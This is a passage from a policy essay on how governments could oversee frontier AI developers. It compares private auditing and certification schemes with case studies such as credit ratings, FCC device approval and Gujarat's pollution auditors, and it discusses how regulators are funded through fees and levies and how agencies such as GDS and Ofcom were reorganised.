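Under Ball's scheme, a government commission would license private bodies that publish safety standards. A developer could ask one of them for a certificate and would then face an audit every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the July breach.

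Developers might all choose the most lenient certifying body. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would then lose its legal protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid a body that also certified careless developers.

Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and it may do too much damage to be usable. In 2002 Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, collapsed after prosecutors charged it over the Enron scandal. Three years later, prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters, and many observers thought they did so for fear of losing another large auditor. A commission with three licensed bodies would face the same problem if revoking one licence exposed half the industry to lawsuits.

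The two schemes also differ in who bears the loss from a mistake. In both Hadfield and Clark's scheme and Ball's, a private regulator that fails can lose its business. But under Ball's, someone harmed by a criminal using a certified model could usually sue only the criminal, who may be impossible to find or have no money. The victim would then lose more from a certifier's mistake than the developer would.

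### Credit ratings before the financial crisis

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors paid for the ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. In 1975 the SEC started using ratings from recognised agencies in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. Other regulators did the same, so many issuers needed a rating whether or not investors trusted it.

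John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) tested whether credit ratings depend on who pays for them by comparing Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of 797 corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Higher ratings are not necessarily wrong, but the timing suggests that Standard & Poor's ratings rose because of the change in who paid, not because the bonds had become safer.

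The worst failures involved securities that banks assembled from thousands of home loans. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies and hire the one that offered the highest rating. According to the official inquiry into the crisis, Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83 per cent of them. The agencies also relied on models that underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country, so the banks' payments were not the only cause.

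Competition does not seem to have made credit ratings more accurate. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that where a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two larger agencies gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. This is a problem for a regulatory market, because competition improves a service only in ways the paying customer cares about.

The government was also unable to correct the rating agencies. In 2006 Congress gave the SEC power to supervise them but forbade it to regulate their methods. The agencies argued in court that their ratings were opinions protected by the constitution as free speech. Standard & Poor's eventually paid $1.375 billion to settle government claims in 2015, long after investors had lost their money. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign an agency to each new security, but the final law only ordered a study, and issuers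 still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

### Radio equipment and the FCC

Phones, routers and other devices that send radio signals need approval before they go on sale in the United States, so that they do not interfere with one another. The FCC once approved them in its own laboratory. In December 1998 it decided to let private certification bodies approve devices too, and the first began work in 2000. At first, the FCC still approved the most novel equipment itself. It handed over more as the certifiers gained experience, and stopped taking applications itself in 2015.

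A manufacturer now pays a laboratory to measure a device's emissions and a certifier to review the results. Approval often takes days, whereas the FCC typically took weeks. No controlled study has compared the two systems, but the FCC's small laboratory probably could not have handled the large number of wireless devices that followed.

Manufacturers choose and pay their certifiers, as bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies, but nothing like the credit ratings disaster followed. One reason is probably that the FCC's limits are numerical and another laboratory can repeat the measurement. Certifiers must also retest a sample of the products they have approved. The FCC kept its own laboratory and engineers. Certifiers have to consult it about certain new technologies, and it can cancel an approval within 30 days.

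The FCC had a good routine for checking devices, but it paid too little attention to who owned the laboratories and was slow to change how it supervised laboratories and certifiers. In March 2021 it put the Chinese company Huawei on a list of suppliers that threaten national security, yet Huawei's own test laboratory kept its FCC recognition until 2024. By the FCC's estimate, about three-quarters of electronics for the American market were tested in laboratories in China. In May 2025 the FCC voted unanimously to bar laboratories and certifiers controlled by listed companies or foreign adversaries, and to make the rest disclose any owner with 5 per cent or more. That September it began to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories.

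### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, often too little to cover the cost of real measurements.

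The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories in two cities. They randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the other 240 with the old one. Over two years, they changed several things for the first group:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common pool, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated about a fifth of the measurements, and auditors did not know which.
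- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. An implausible number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors invented them. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the false reporting was due at least partly to incentives, not just to dishonest firms.

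The factories in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much factories differ from one another). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. In 2015 Gujarat added random assignment of auditors to its rules.

The researchers changed everything at once, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. A regulator that adopted only the random assignment might get a smaller effect. The result also depended on a regulator that could punish serious violations. If it had ignored the honest reports, factories would have had little reason to install filters.

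### What makes an outside audit trustworthy

An auditor should not depend on the company it audits for its next contract. Many laws forbid fees that depend on an audit's result, but an auditor on a fixed fee still hopes the company will hire it again. Gujarat removed this incentive by taking away the company's choice of auditor and its control over the auditor's payment.

The FCC's experience suggests that letting companies pay their own testers does less harm when someone else can repeat the test. A bond rating is much harder to check, since the borrower may take years to default. AI audits include both kinds of work. A second team can rerun a hacking test if the first has recorded the model version, the token budget and how it counted refusals, and if the developer keeps that version available. Judging whether a developer's safety plan is adequate is more like rating a bond. Governments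 could therefore leave repeatable tests to outside auditors fairly safely, but should be more careful about letting a company choose who judges its safety plan.

Random re-checks need public staff who can run the tests or recognise when one was done badly. Public officials may also know things that a fixed procedure misses. In another Gujarat experiment, Duflo and her colleagues had the regulator inspect randomly chosen factories about twice as often, but average pollution hardly fell. Officials had already been aiming many of their visits at the factories they suspected of polluting the most.

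Outside auditing can reduce the number of experts a government needs, but the government still needs some. A public team that re-checks one in five of the auditors' tests can be much smaller than one that runs every test itself, but its members must be at least as skilled as the auditors.

### Outside testers of AI today

AI developers already use outside testers. Anthropic hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific in 2023 to study whether its models could help someone build biological weapons. The non-profits METR and Apollo Research test models for several developers. METR does not charge developers for its evaluations, so payment is not always the main concern. Before release, however, a tester can examine only what the developer provides, for as long as the developer allows. A tester that publishes an embarrassing result may worry that it will get the next model late or not at all. A right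 of access would remove this worry, as a common pool removed a similar worry for Gujarat's auditors.

Auditors with access to a model would still need to know what to test for. Martino Lena points out that additional experts still grade a model against standards its developer set. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to justify some of their criteria, such as how much risk they accept, but gives them considerable freedom over what counts as a good justification. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own plan may approve a company with a weak plan.

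In the EU, outside auditors could inspect computing records and rerun tests to check the declarations that the open letter of November 2026 said should be verified. The Commission could assign these auditors at random without a change to the AI Act, because it can choose the experts for its own evaluations. It would still need staff to write the contracts and repeat some of the auditors' work.

### American laws on AI auditors

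Illinois is the first state to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law in July 2026. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the audits start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Auditors must get access to unredacted material and may have no financial interest in the developer beyond their fee, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, but the developer still chooses and pays them.

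California took the opposite approach in September by giving auditors official recognition without requiring anyone to hire them. By January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" and procedures for removing bad ones (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It must also review the criteria regularly as technology changes. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a public register of AI auditors.

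An early version of SB 813 was closer to Ball's proposal. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption, so under the final law an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it. Developers gain less from an audit, but victims do not lose their case because of an auditor's mistake.

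The most complete licensing scheme is still a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July. A developer would have to hire a licensed verifier if it had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over three years, had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The verifier could demand unredacted records and interview staff. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not see the report first and press for changes.

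The bill requires licence applicants to explain how their tests will keep pace with new models, and the Commerce Department must revoke a licence if technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete. The department must also revoke a licence if models the verifier approved turn out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This exception rewards verifiers for finding faults, although a verifier might list every conceivable fault to protect itself.

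| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main check on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Government measures outcomes and can revoke the licence |
| Ball's proposal | Developer, if it opts in | Not specified, though certifiers compete on cost | Loss of licence, which also removes clients' legal protection |
| Gujarat trial | Random assignment | Common pool | Secret re-checks, later with pay for accuracy |
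| Illinois law | Developer | Developer | Rules on independence |
| California law | Developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer | Loss of official designation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Loss of licence |

Under all the American schemes, developers choose their own auditors. Congress could change the bill so that developers paid into a pool and the Commerce Department assigned the verifiers. With so few developers and perhaps three or four verifiers, random assignment would be less effective than in Gujarat, and one verifier might learn the secrets of two rivals. Rotating verifiers every couple of years would still stop a developer from keeping a lenient one.

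The Commerce Department would also have to judge the verifiers' methods, which would strain its small AI centre. Under the bill, expert panels would advise on licences, but officials would still have to make the decision when the panels disagreed. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so a developer that trained dangerous models efficiently enough to stay below it might never need a verifier.

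Much of the campaign for licensed verifiers comes from Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when the 2025 proposal appeared. Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. OpenAI also supports compulsory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer has less to fear from an auditor it can choose, though OpenAI's support does not show that the audits would be weak.

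Other states have been more cautious or are at an early stage. Virginia ordered a study of whether such a scheme is feasible, according to PolicyRisk. Connecticut's House voted 131 to 17 for a bill that would let a state department approve up to five verifiers. In May, Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the bill was awaiting the governor's signature.

A federal law could restrict these state experiments. Obernolte's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, combined verification organisations with a three-year limit on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to speed up two AI safety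 bills. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

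## Paying for the work: budgets, fees and levies

Outside auditors can shift some of the cost of testing to developers, but the officials who license the auditors and repeat their tests still need a budget. Governments fund regulators in three main ways. A yearly appropriation is a sum that the legislature votes the agency from general taxation. An application fee is what a company pays when it asks for something, such as approval of a drug. A levy is a share of the regulator's costs that every company in an industry pays, whether or not it has asked for anything. The term "user fee" covers both application fees and levies.

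| | Speed | Stability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yearly appropriation** | Staff numbers may not keep up with the workload | Can change with every budget | No money from industry, but politicians can punish unwelcome decisions |
| **Fee per application** | Income rises with the workload, and companies that pay can ask for deadlines | Falls when companies apply less often | The agency may want to please applicants |
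| **Levy** | Gives no direct reason to decide faster | Steady if many companies pay | Weaker if the agency loses money when a company leaves |

A levy can spare taxpayers the cost of a regulator while leaving politicians in control of its budget. Fees on share trades cover the SEC's costs, and telecoms companies cover the FCC's, but Congress still sets both agencies' budgets each year.

### Fees in return for deadlines

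The FDA resisted user fees for decades. Woodcock and Junod's *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, a history published by the agency, recounts that officials saw drug review as a service to the public rather than to companies. A 1983 internal study warned that companies would have more influence over reviews once they paid for them. From 1985 the Reagan administration regularly proposed fees to replace some of the FDA's tax money. Congress rejected the fees and restored the money, sometimes so late that the agency had already warned its staff of possible layoffs.

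The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 ended the stalemate. The drug industry's association agreed to fees on four conditions: the money had to add to the FDA's tax funding, pay only for reviewing drugs and biologics, be reasonable in amount, and come with a long-term commitment to improve the review process. Companies expected to gain because approval one month sooner was worth more than the fee. In return, the FDA promised to act within six months on priority applications, which were for drugs that seemed much better than existing ones, and within 12 months on the rest. Acting meant finishing the review and replying. The agency's negotiators thought a credible review required that the reply could be a refusal.

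In 1993 the FDA charged $100,000 for a full application. Charging only for applications could have left it unable to pay its newly hired reviewers in a year with few applications, so it planned to raise a third of the money from applications, a third from products already on sale and a third from factories. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) found that the agency still collected about $57 million less than it had expected between 1998 and 2002, because companies submitted fewer applications. A Federal Register notice for fiscal year 2026 shows that applications now supply 20 per cent of the revenue and yearly charges, which are a form of levy, supply the other 80 per cent.

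Other countries also rely on industry money. Demasi (2022), writing in the medical journal BMJ, surveyed six leading drug regulators and found that industry fees supplied most of their budgets.

### More reviewers and faster approvals

The FDA's staff for reviewing drugs and biologics grew from the equivalent of 1,277 full-time posts in 1992 to 2,346 in 2000. Between 1993 and 2001, the median approval time fell from 27 months to 14 for standard drugs and from 21 months to six for priority drugs.

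Drug approval times would have fallen somewhat even without the fees. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, used data on 662 approvals to estimate by how much. They allowed for the type of drug, its priority status and the existing trend, since approval times were already falling by 1.7 per cent a year. They estimated that approval times would have dropped from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002 without the Act. The actual 2002 figure was 14.2 months, so by this estimate the Act accounts for about six months of the ten-month fall, mostly in its first five years.

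This estimate does not show whether industry money achieved anything that tax money could not have. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and others, 2003) compared 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, a period in which staff numbers rose and fell for various reasons. It found that reviews shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff, and that the amount of funding mattered much more than its source. Carpenter said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) that extra staff had visibly shortened approvals several years before the Act.

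The two findings are compatible, because the Act worked largely by paying for staff. But the figure of 3.3 months can't hold at every staffing level, and extra reviewers must have helped less as their number grew. The FDA added more than 1,000 reviewing posts between 1992 and 2000, which at that rate would have cut approval times by about 35 months, more than the whole wait in 1993. The comparison also leaves out politics. Tax money might have worked just as well, but Congress had provided too little of it for years.

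This suggests that the case for user fees at an AI oversight body depends on whether they would bring in more or steadier money than the legislature would otherwise provide.

### What the fees left out

The fees made drug review grow at the expense of the FDA's other work. To collect them, the agency had to keep spending at least as much tax money on drug review as before, adjusted for inflation. It could not calculate the exact minimum until the end of the year, so it spent extra to be safe. It also had to find about $250 million for pay rises that Congress had ordered but not funded. Staffing for food, medical devices and other work outside drug review fell from 7,736 posts in 1992 to 6,571 in 2000, and GAO reported fewer inspections of device manufacturers.

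For the first ten years, the rules also let the FDA spend the fees on reviewing new drugs but not on the wider monitoring of drugs already on sale. Vioxx reached the market during this period. In 2002 Congress relaxed the restriction, and the agency planned to spend about $71 million of fee income on monitoring over five years. An AI regulator whose fees paid only for tests before release would similarly struggle to pay for incident investigations or tests of open-weight models.

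Deadlines changed how the staff worked. The FDA approved 54 per cent of standard applications in the first round of review in 1998, but only 37 per cent in 2001. GAO explains that reviewers who found a problem late in the process could meet the deadline by sending the company a letter listing what it still had to fix, even though the drug was not yet approved. New targets added in 1997 also required more meetings with companies, and each meeting took between 125 and 545 hours of staff time. Some reviewers skipped training to keep up. Companies also hired away many of the best new reviewers after about two years, just as they had become productive.

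Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the current authority expires in September 2027, according to FDA's *PDUFA VIII*. Renewal usefully forces the agency, companies and Congress to reconsider the targets on a known date. In the theory's terms, it is a routine for changing other routines. But it also gives companies a regular chance to bargain with their regulator, which knows it would lose much of its staff if the talks failed. A regular review also need not change much. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII* that the proposal for 2028 to 2032 keeps the existing targets for reviewing new drugs.

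The fees also don't protect the FDA from political disputes. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026) points out that the agency stops collecting them when Congress fails to pass a budget and the government shuts down. The job cuts of 2025 also went ahead even though the agency's drug reviews depended heavily on industry money.

### Deadlines and drug safety

Faster reviews could lead regulators to approve more unsafe drugs. GAO calculated the share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. It rose from 1.56 per cent of drugs approved between 1993 and 1996 to 5.34 per cent of those approved between 1997 and 2000. But between the eight years before the Act and the eight years after it, the share rose only from 3.10 to 3.47 per cent. The FDA objected that there were too few withdrawals to support any conclusion. The figures for recent drugs are also biased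 downwards, because there had been less time to discover their faults. Vioxx, for example, was later withdrawn but was still on sale when GAO published its figures.

Ernst Berndt and the same co-authors returned to the question in 2005 and found no statistically significant change in the rate of safety withdrawals after the Act. This result is reassuring about the programme as a whole, but the overall rate may not reveal a problem with a particular group of drugs, such as those that reviewers approved in a hurry.

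In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at any other time. If the deadline had pushed reviewers to approve drugs before resolving their doubts, the first group should have had more safety problems later. In their data, 14 per cent of the drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or the FDA's strongest warning, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

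FDA economists led by Clark Nardinelli checked the study against the agency's own records. They found errors in the data, and the link was not statistically significant in their own analysis. Carpenter accepted that the study had missed four or five warnings, but replied that the FDA's records had also missed several. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others.

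The corrected result still shows a threefold difference, but it rests on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Moving a few drugs between columns could change the conclusion, so the two sides argued over individual warnings. The drugs approved near deadlines may also have been harder cases, although the hardest cases often take longer than the deadline allows, and the comparison group included drugs the FDA approved late. The dispute continued for years. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, challenged a larger analysis that Carpenter and three co-authors had published in 2012.

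I would take the risk seriously, though it is unproven. It comes from the deadline rather than the fee, and a regulator funded by taxes can have deadlines too. Drug agencies in several countries also approve more drugs at the ends of months and years, though no law requires it. An AI regulator could reduce the risk by letting reviewers extend a deadline if they give a written reason, and by later checking whether models cleared in the last few days before a deadline had more incidents than other models.

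### Supervisors who can lose their customers

Fees threaten independence more when a company can choose which regulator it pays. American banks can choose between a national and a state charter, and the choice determines who supervises them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, depends on their fees. State authorities also charge the banks they supervise, while the federal agencies that share this work do not charge for examinations. A bank that changes its charter therefore moves its fees from one supervisor to another.

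The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, was lenient with the bank that paid it the most in fees. That bank, Washington Mutual, supplied between 12 and 15 per cent of the agency's income. A Senate investigation found that the agency's examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, but that the agency did little to make the bank correct them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the agency two years later. The fees may not have caused the leniency, since supervisors with other sources of income also missed the dangers of those years.

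Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, tried to isolate the effect of the fees. Large banks pay more than small ones but also differ from them in many other ways, so a simple comparison would reveal little about the fees' effect. They used the fee schedules, in which the rate on each additional dollar of assets changes at fixed asset levels, where a bank's business does not suddenly change. They found that higher fees led to more lenient supervision, and that the banks took more risk. This design is better than a comparison of large and small payers, though it measures leniency mainly through the behaviour of banks, which also depends on their managers.

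*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) measured leniency more clearly. By law, federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same banks at fixed intervals, so the study could compare the ratings each gave the same bank. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. This fits the fee explanation, because only the state supervisors charged these banks fees. But the state supervisors also had fewer resources and worried more about the local economy, and the study did not test the effect of fee income.

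The OCC charges banks with poor ratings a surcharge because they take more work to supervise, according to its *Notice of Fees*. Lowering a rating therefore brings the OCC more income, which partly offsets the risk of losing the bank's fees, but the surcharge also gives the bank another reason to change its charter.

A leading AI developer can't choose another regulator within the EU, but there are so few of them that one could easily pay a third of a levy. If the regulator's income depended on how many models were on sale, it would cut its own budget by ordering a model's withdrawal. Legislators can avoid this by fixing the levy's total first and then dividing it among the developers. If one leaves, the others cover its share and the regulator's income stays the same.

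### The Digital Services Act fee

The EU already finances some of its technology regulation in this way. Under the Digital Services Act, its law on online content, the Commission supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Those companies pay for the supervision:

1. The Commission estimates what the work will cost in the coming year.
2. It divides the cost among the services, mainly in proportion to their average monthly users in the EU.
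3. It caps each company's payment at 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income, or profit, in the previous year.
4. It shares out what the cap has left unpaid among companies that have not reached their own caps.

Suppose supervision costs €6 million and three platforms have equal numbers of users. Each would owe €2 million. If one made a loss, its cap would be zero and the other two would owe €3 million each, provided each had made at least €6 billion in profit.

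Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023. They complained that profitable companies had to pay while loss-making platforms with many users did not, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025). The sums were small for companies of their size. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024.

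On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the two companies' fees, but for a different reason. The Commission had counted users with a common method based on data from outside companies, and had attached this method to its decisions on individual fees. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the judges considered the method an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act.

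The judges did not dispute that Meta and TikTok had to pay, so the companies got no refund. The court kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly and issue new decisions. The two sides had two months and ten days to appeal. Without an appeal, the Commission's deadline would have been around 20 November 2026. Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, point out that the court did not decide whether it was fair to rely on outside data. The companies could therefore return to court with their original complaint if the Commission adopts a new delegated act.

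The AI Act contains no comparable fee, so legislators would have to add one. They could avoid the Commission's mistake by requiring the whole method to be set in a delegated act. They should also base the fee on something other than the number of users, which is a poor guide to how much work an AI model creates for regulators. A model with few users may still be able to help with a cyberattack. A cap based on profit would suit AI even less, because a developer can take in billions in revenue, spend more than that on computing, and owe nothing.

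### What a levy would cost AI developers

Suppose the EU wanted a unit of 160 people, about four times the size of its current AI safety unit, and paid for it with a levy on the leading developers. The figures below are assumptions to show the calculation, not budget estimates.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 160 people at €200,000 each, including pensions, offices and support | €32 million |
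| Computing for evaluations | 20 models, each with 5,000 test runs of 50 million tokens, at €5 per million tokens | €25 million |
| Outside experts and secure facilities | Fixed sum | €8 million |
| **Total** | | **€65 million** |

If the developers' combined yearly revenue from AI was €50 billion, the levy would be:

€65 million ÷ €50 billion = 0.13 per cent

A developer with revenue of €10 billion would pay €13 million. If combined revenue was only €20 billion, the rate would be about 0.33 per cent, and if it was €100 billion, 0.065 per cent. The rate is low in each case, so the cost to developers is a weak argument against a levy. Legislators would have more trouble defining which revenue counts. A company that sells only access to its models has a clear figure for its AI revenue, but one that builds them into a search engine or office software could argue for years about how much of its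 income comes from AI.

Fees capped as they are in the Digital Services Act would not raise enough. A developer with €10 billion in revenue and €1 billion in profit would pay at most €500,000, and one that made a loss would pay nothing.

Staff account for only about half of the total, and the cost of testing could grow much faster than the payroll. Suppose each year a test needed three times as many tokens, while the price of a token halved. The computing bill would rise by half each year, from €25 million to about €84 million after three years. With the same number of employees and yearly pay rises of 4 per cent, staff would then cost about €36 million, and the whole budget would have almost doubled, to €128 million.

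A budget that rose only with wages or prices would soon be too small. The regulator could easily save money on test runs, which it can cut more quickly than staff. Using 2.5 million tokens per run instead of 50 million would reduce its computing bill from €25 million to €1.25 million. But the British institute's experiments showed that runs with fewer tokens reveal much less of what the models can do, so the shortage of money would weaken oversight even if nobody lobbied for that.

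A levy set as a fixed share of revenue would grow with the industry, but it would shrink in a downturn, when developers might be cutting their own safety work. Under its present system, the FDA instead adjusts the total it collects each year for the expected workload, and it can add money to a reserve. An AI regulator could do the same with a published formula based on the number of models, the tokens each test needs and the price of computing. Developers could check the calculation, and the regulator would not have to ask the legislature for more money every time tests became longer.

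Much of the computing money would go back to the developers, because a regulator that tests a closed model usually has to buy tokens from the company that made it. A law could require developers to provide this computing for free, which would cut the first year's levy to as little as €40 million. But tests on a developer's own computers could show the company what the regulator was looking for. The regulator would need a contractual or legal guarantee that the company would not record the test questions or train its models on them. It would also need enough computing of its own to run the most sensitive tests.

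## Reorganising an agency around a new technology

Besides funding staff and computing, governments have to decide where the new people will work, what decisions they can make, and which old tasks an agency will drop to make room for them. Governments have handled this in four main ways: setting up new units, giving existing regulators new duties, breaking up regulators that failed, and building specialist centres inside agencies that otherwise stayed the same.

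### A new unit: the Government Digital Service

In 2009 fewer than 20 companies received 80 per cent of the £16 billion that the British government spent yearly on information technology (IT), according to OECD figures that Kattel quotes. A series of expensive failures had made this a political problem. In 2010 Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur, reviewed the government's websites and recommended a central team with complete control over how people dealt with government online. The Government Digital Service (GDS) opened the following year under Mike Bracken, who had led The Guardian's move to digital publishing.

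GDS brought in designers and engineers who did not work like civil servants, but it was part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Departments needed its approval for digital projects costing more than £100,000. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017) gives GDS's own estimate that these controls saved £1.3 billion in five years. Kattel attributes the early success to the freedom of a new organisation, combined with capable new leadership and strong political support. Innovation teams in government often have this freedom but lack the power to put their ideas into practice.

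Distance did help one of GDS's partners, the driver licensing agency in Swansea, which cut its running costs by 19 per cent in two years while moving its services online. *The rise and fall of GDS* (Ross, 2018) quotes Bracken's explanation as "nobody was looking! Swansea is a long way away". But Bracken called this an exception, and advised other governments that digital leaders need "proximity to political power". Both remarks make sense if a team tests its methods where few people will interfere, and has a minister who can make the rest of government adopt them.

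The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) chose 25 public services to rebuild as examples. By March 2015, 15 were live and five more were on public trial. But when GDS reviewed the 22 it had data for, the benefits exceeded the costs in only 12. In nearly two-thirds of the examples, the better website had led to no improvement in the older computer systems behind it. An AI oversight body could make the same mistake if it builds excellent new tests but the officials who receive the results go on deciding cases as before.

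GDS lost influence after 2015, when Bracken resigned and Francis Maude, the minister who had backed it, left the Cabinet Office. Its budget did not fall, and it received £455 million for the next four years. Department heads answer personally to Parliament for their departments' spending, so they had little reason to give up control to a central team. GDS also put too much effort into small spending requests. In 2015–16, requests for up to £1 million took 47 per cent of the staff time spent on spending controls but produced 1 per cent of the savings.

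In 2018 GDS lost responsibility for data policy to another department. A year later, according to Global Government Forum's *UK’s digital strategy has lost momentum, say MPs* (2019), a parliamentary committee concluded that GDS had "lost its way" and blamed a lack of political leadership. The government split off part of GDS in 2021 and merged it back in January 2025. Under the *Digital Assurance Playbook* (2026), departments have not needed central approval for most digital spending since April 2026, though they must list projects above £5 million in a shared register.

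Maude's departure is the obvious explanation, but Kattel and Ville Takala offer another in *Dynamic capabilities in the public sector* (2021), based on interviews with current and former staff. They argue that GDS was weakened by its own success, because it turned digital work into a profession across government, which made its methods ordinary and left it with less that was new to offer. If Maude's departure was decisive, a new unit should get its powers written into law while it still has a patron, but if Kattel and Takala are right, legal powers will not be enough and the unit must also keep developing new skills while it teaches others its current ones. The audit gives some support to Kattel and Takala's explanation. Departments had widely adopted the methods GDS promoted, while GDS had let its own guidance deteriorate, with overlapping documents and broken links.

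### Whether an AI institute can stay at the edge

Breznitz and Ornston (2013), in *The Revolutionary Power of Peripheral Agencies*, make a stronger case for distance. They studied Finland and Israel, which started with little high-technology industry and became very successful in it, and argued that the boldest new policies tend to come from agencies with few resources and little prestige. Politicians have less reason to interfere with such an agency, so its staff can try unusual ideas. Larger bodies then expand the ones that work. But success makes the agency prominent, politicians take an interest, and it becomes less inventive.

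The AI Security Institute says it was designed "like a startup in the government", and it does hire and work like one. But it has a large budget, backing from the Prime Minister's office and priority access to public supercomputers, so it is not a peripheral agency in Breznitz and Ornston's sense. In this respect it is more like GDS under Maude than the small Finnish and Israeli agencies, and losing its backers is a greater risk to it than becoming well known.

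An AI agency may not be able to stay obscure anyway. Breznitz and Ornston (2018), in *The politics of partial success*, argue that the peripheral model works less well once a field becomes politically important. Newer innovation agencies in Singapore, Sweden and Ireland faced a sharper trade-off between trying out new policies and getting them carried out. Kattel later praised the Swedish agency, Vinnova, for the changes it made from 2018, so scholars can reach different verdicts on the same agency within a few years. The American AI centre, with its much smaller budget, was closer to the peripheral model than the British institute, but the White House still took a direct interest in it in 2026.

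The argument also assumes that a larger body will expand whatever the small one invents. A ministry can expand a successful grant scheme by giving it more money, but if the British institute invents a better test for dangerous models, no British regulator has the power to make developers pass it. An AI oversight body could still use the idea on a smaller scale by giving a few testers a modest budget and permission to fail. On a fixed date each year, its managers would have to decide which of the new methods to adopt.

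### A new duty: Ofcom and online safety

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, took over the work of five bodies in December 2003 that had dealt separately with telecoms, commercial television, radio, broadcasting standards and the radio spectrum. Parliament and ministers later added postal services, the BBC and video-sharing websites. Ofcom therefore had a good deal of practice at absorbing new work by October 2023, when the Online Safety Act made it responsible for illegal and harmful online content.

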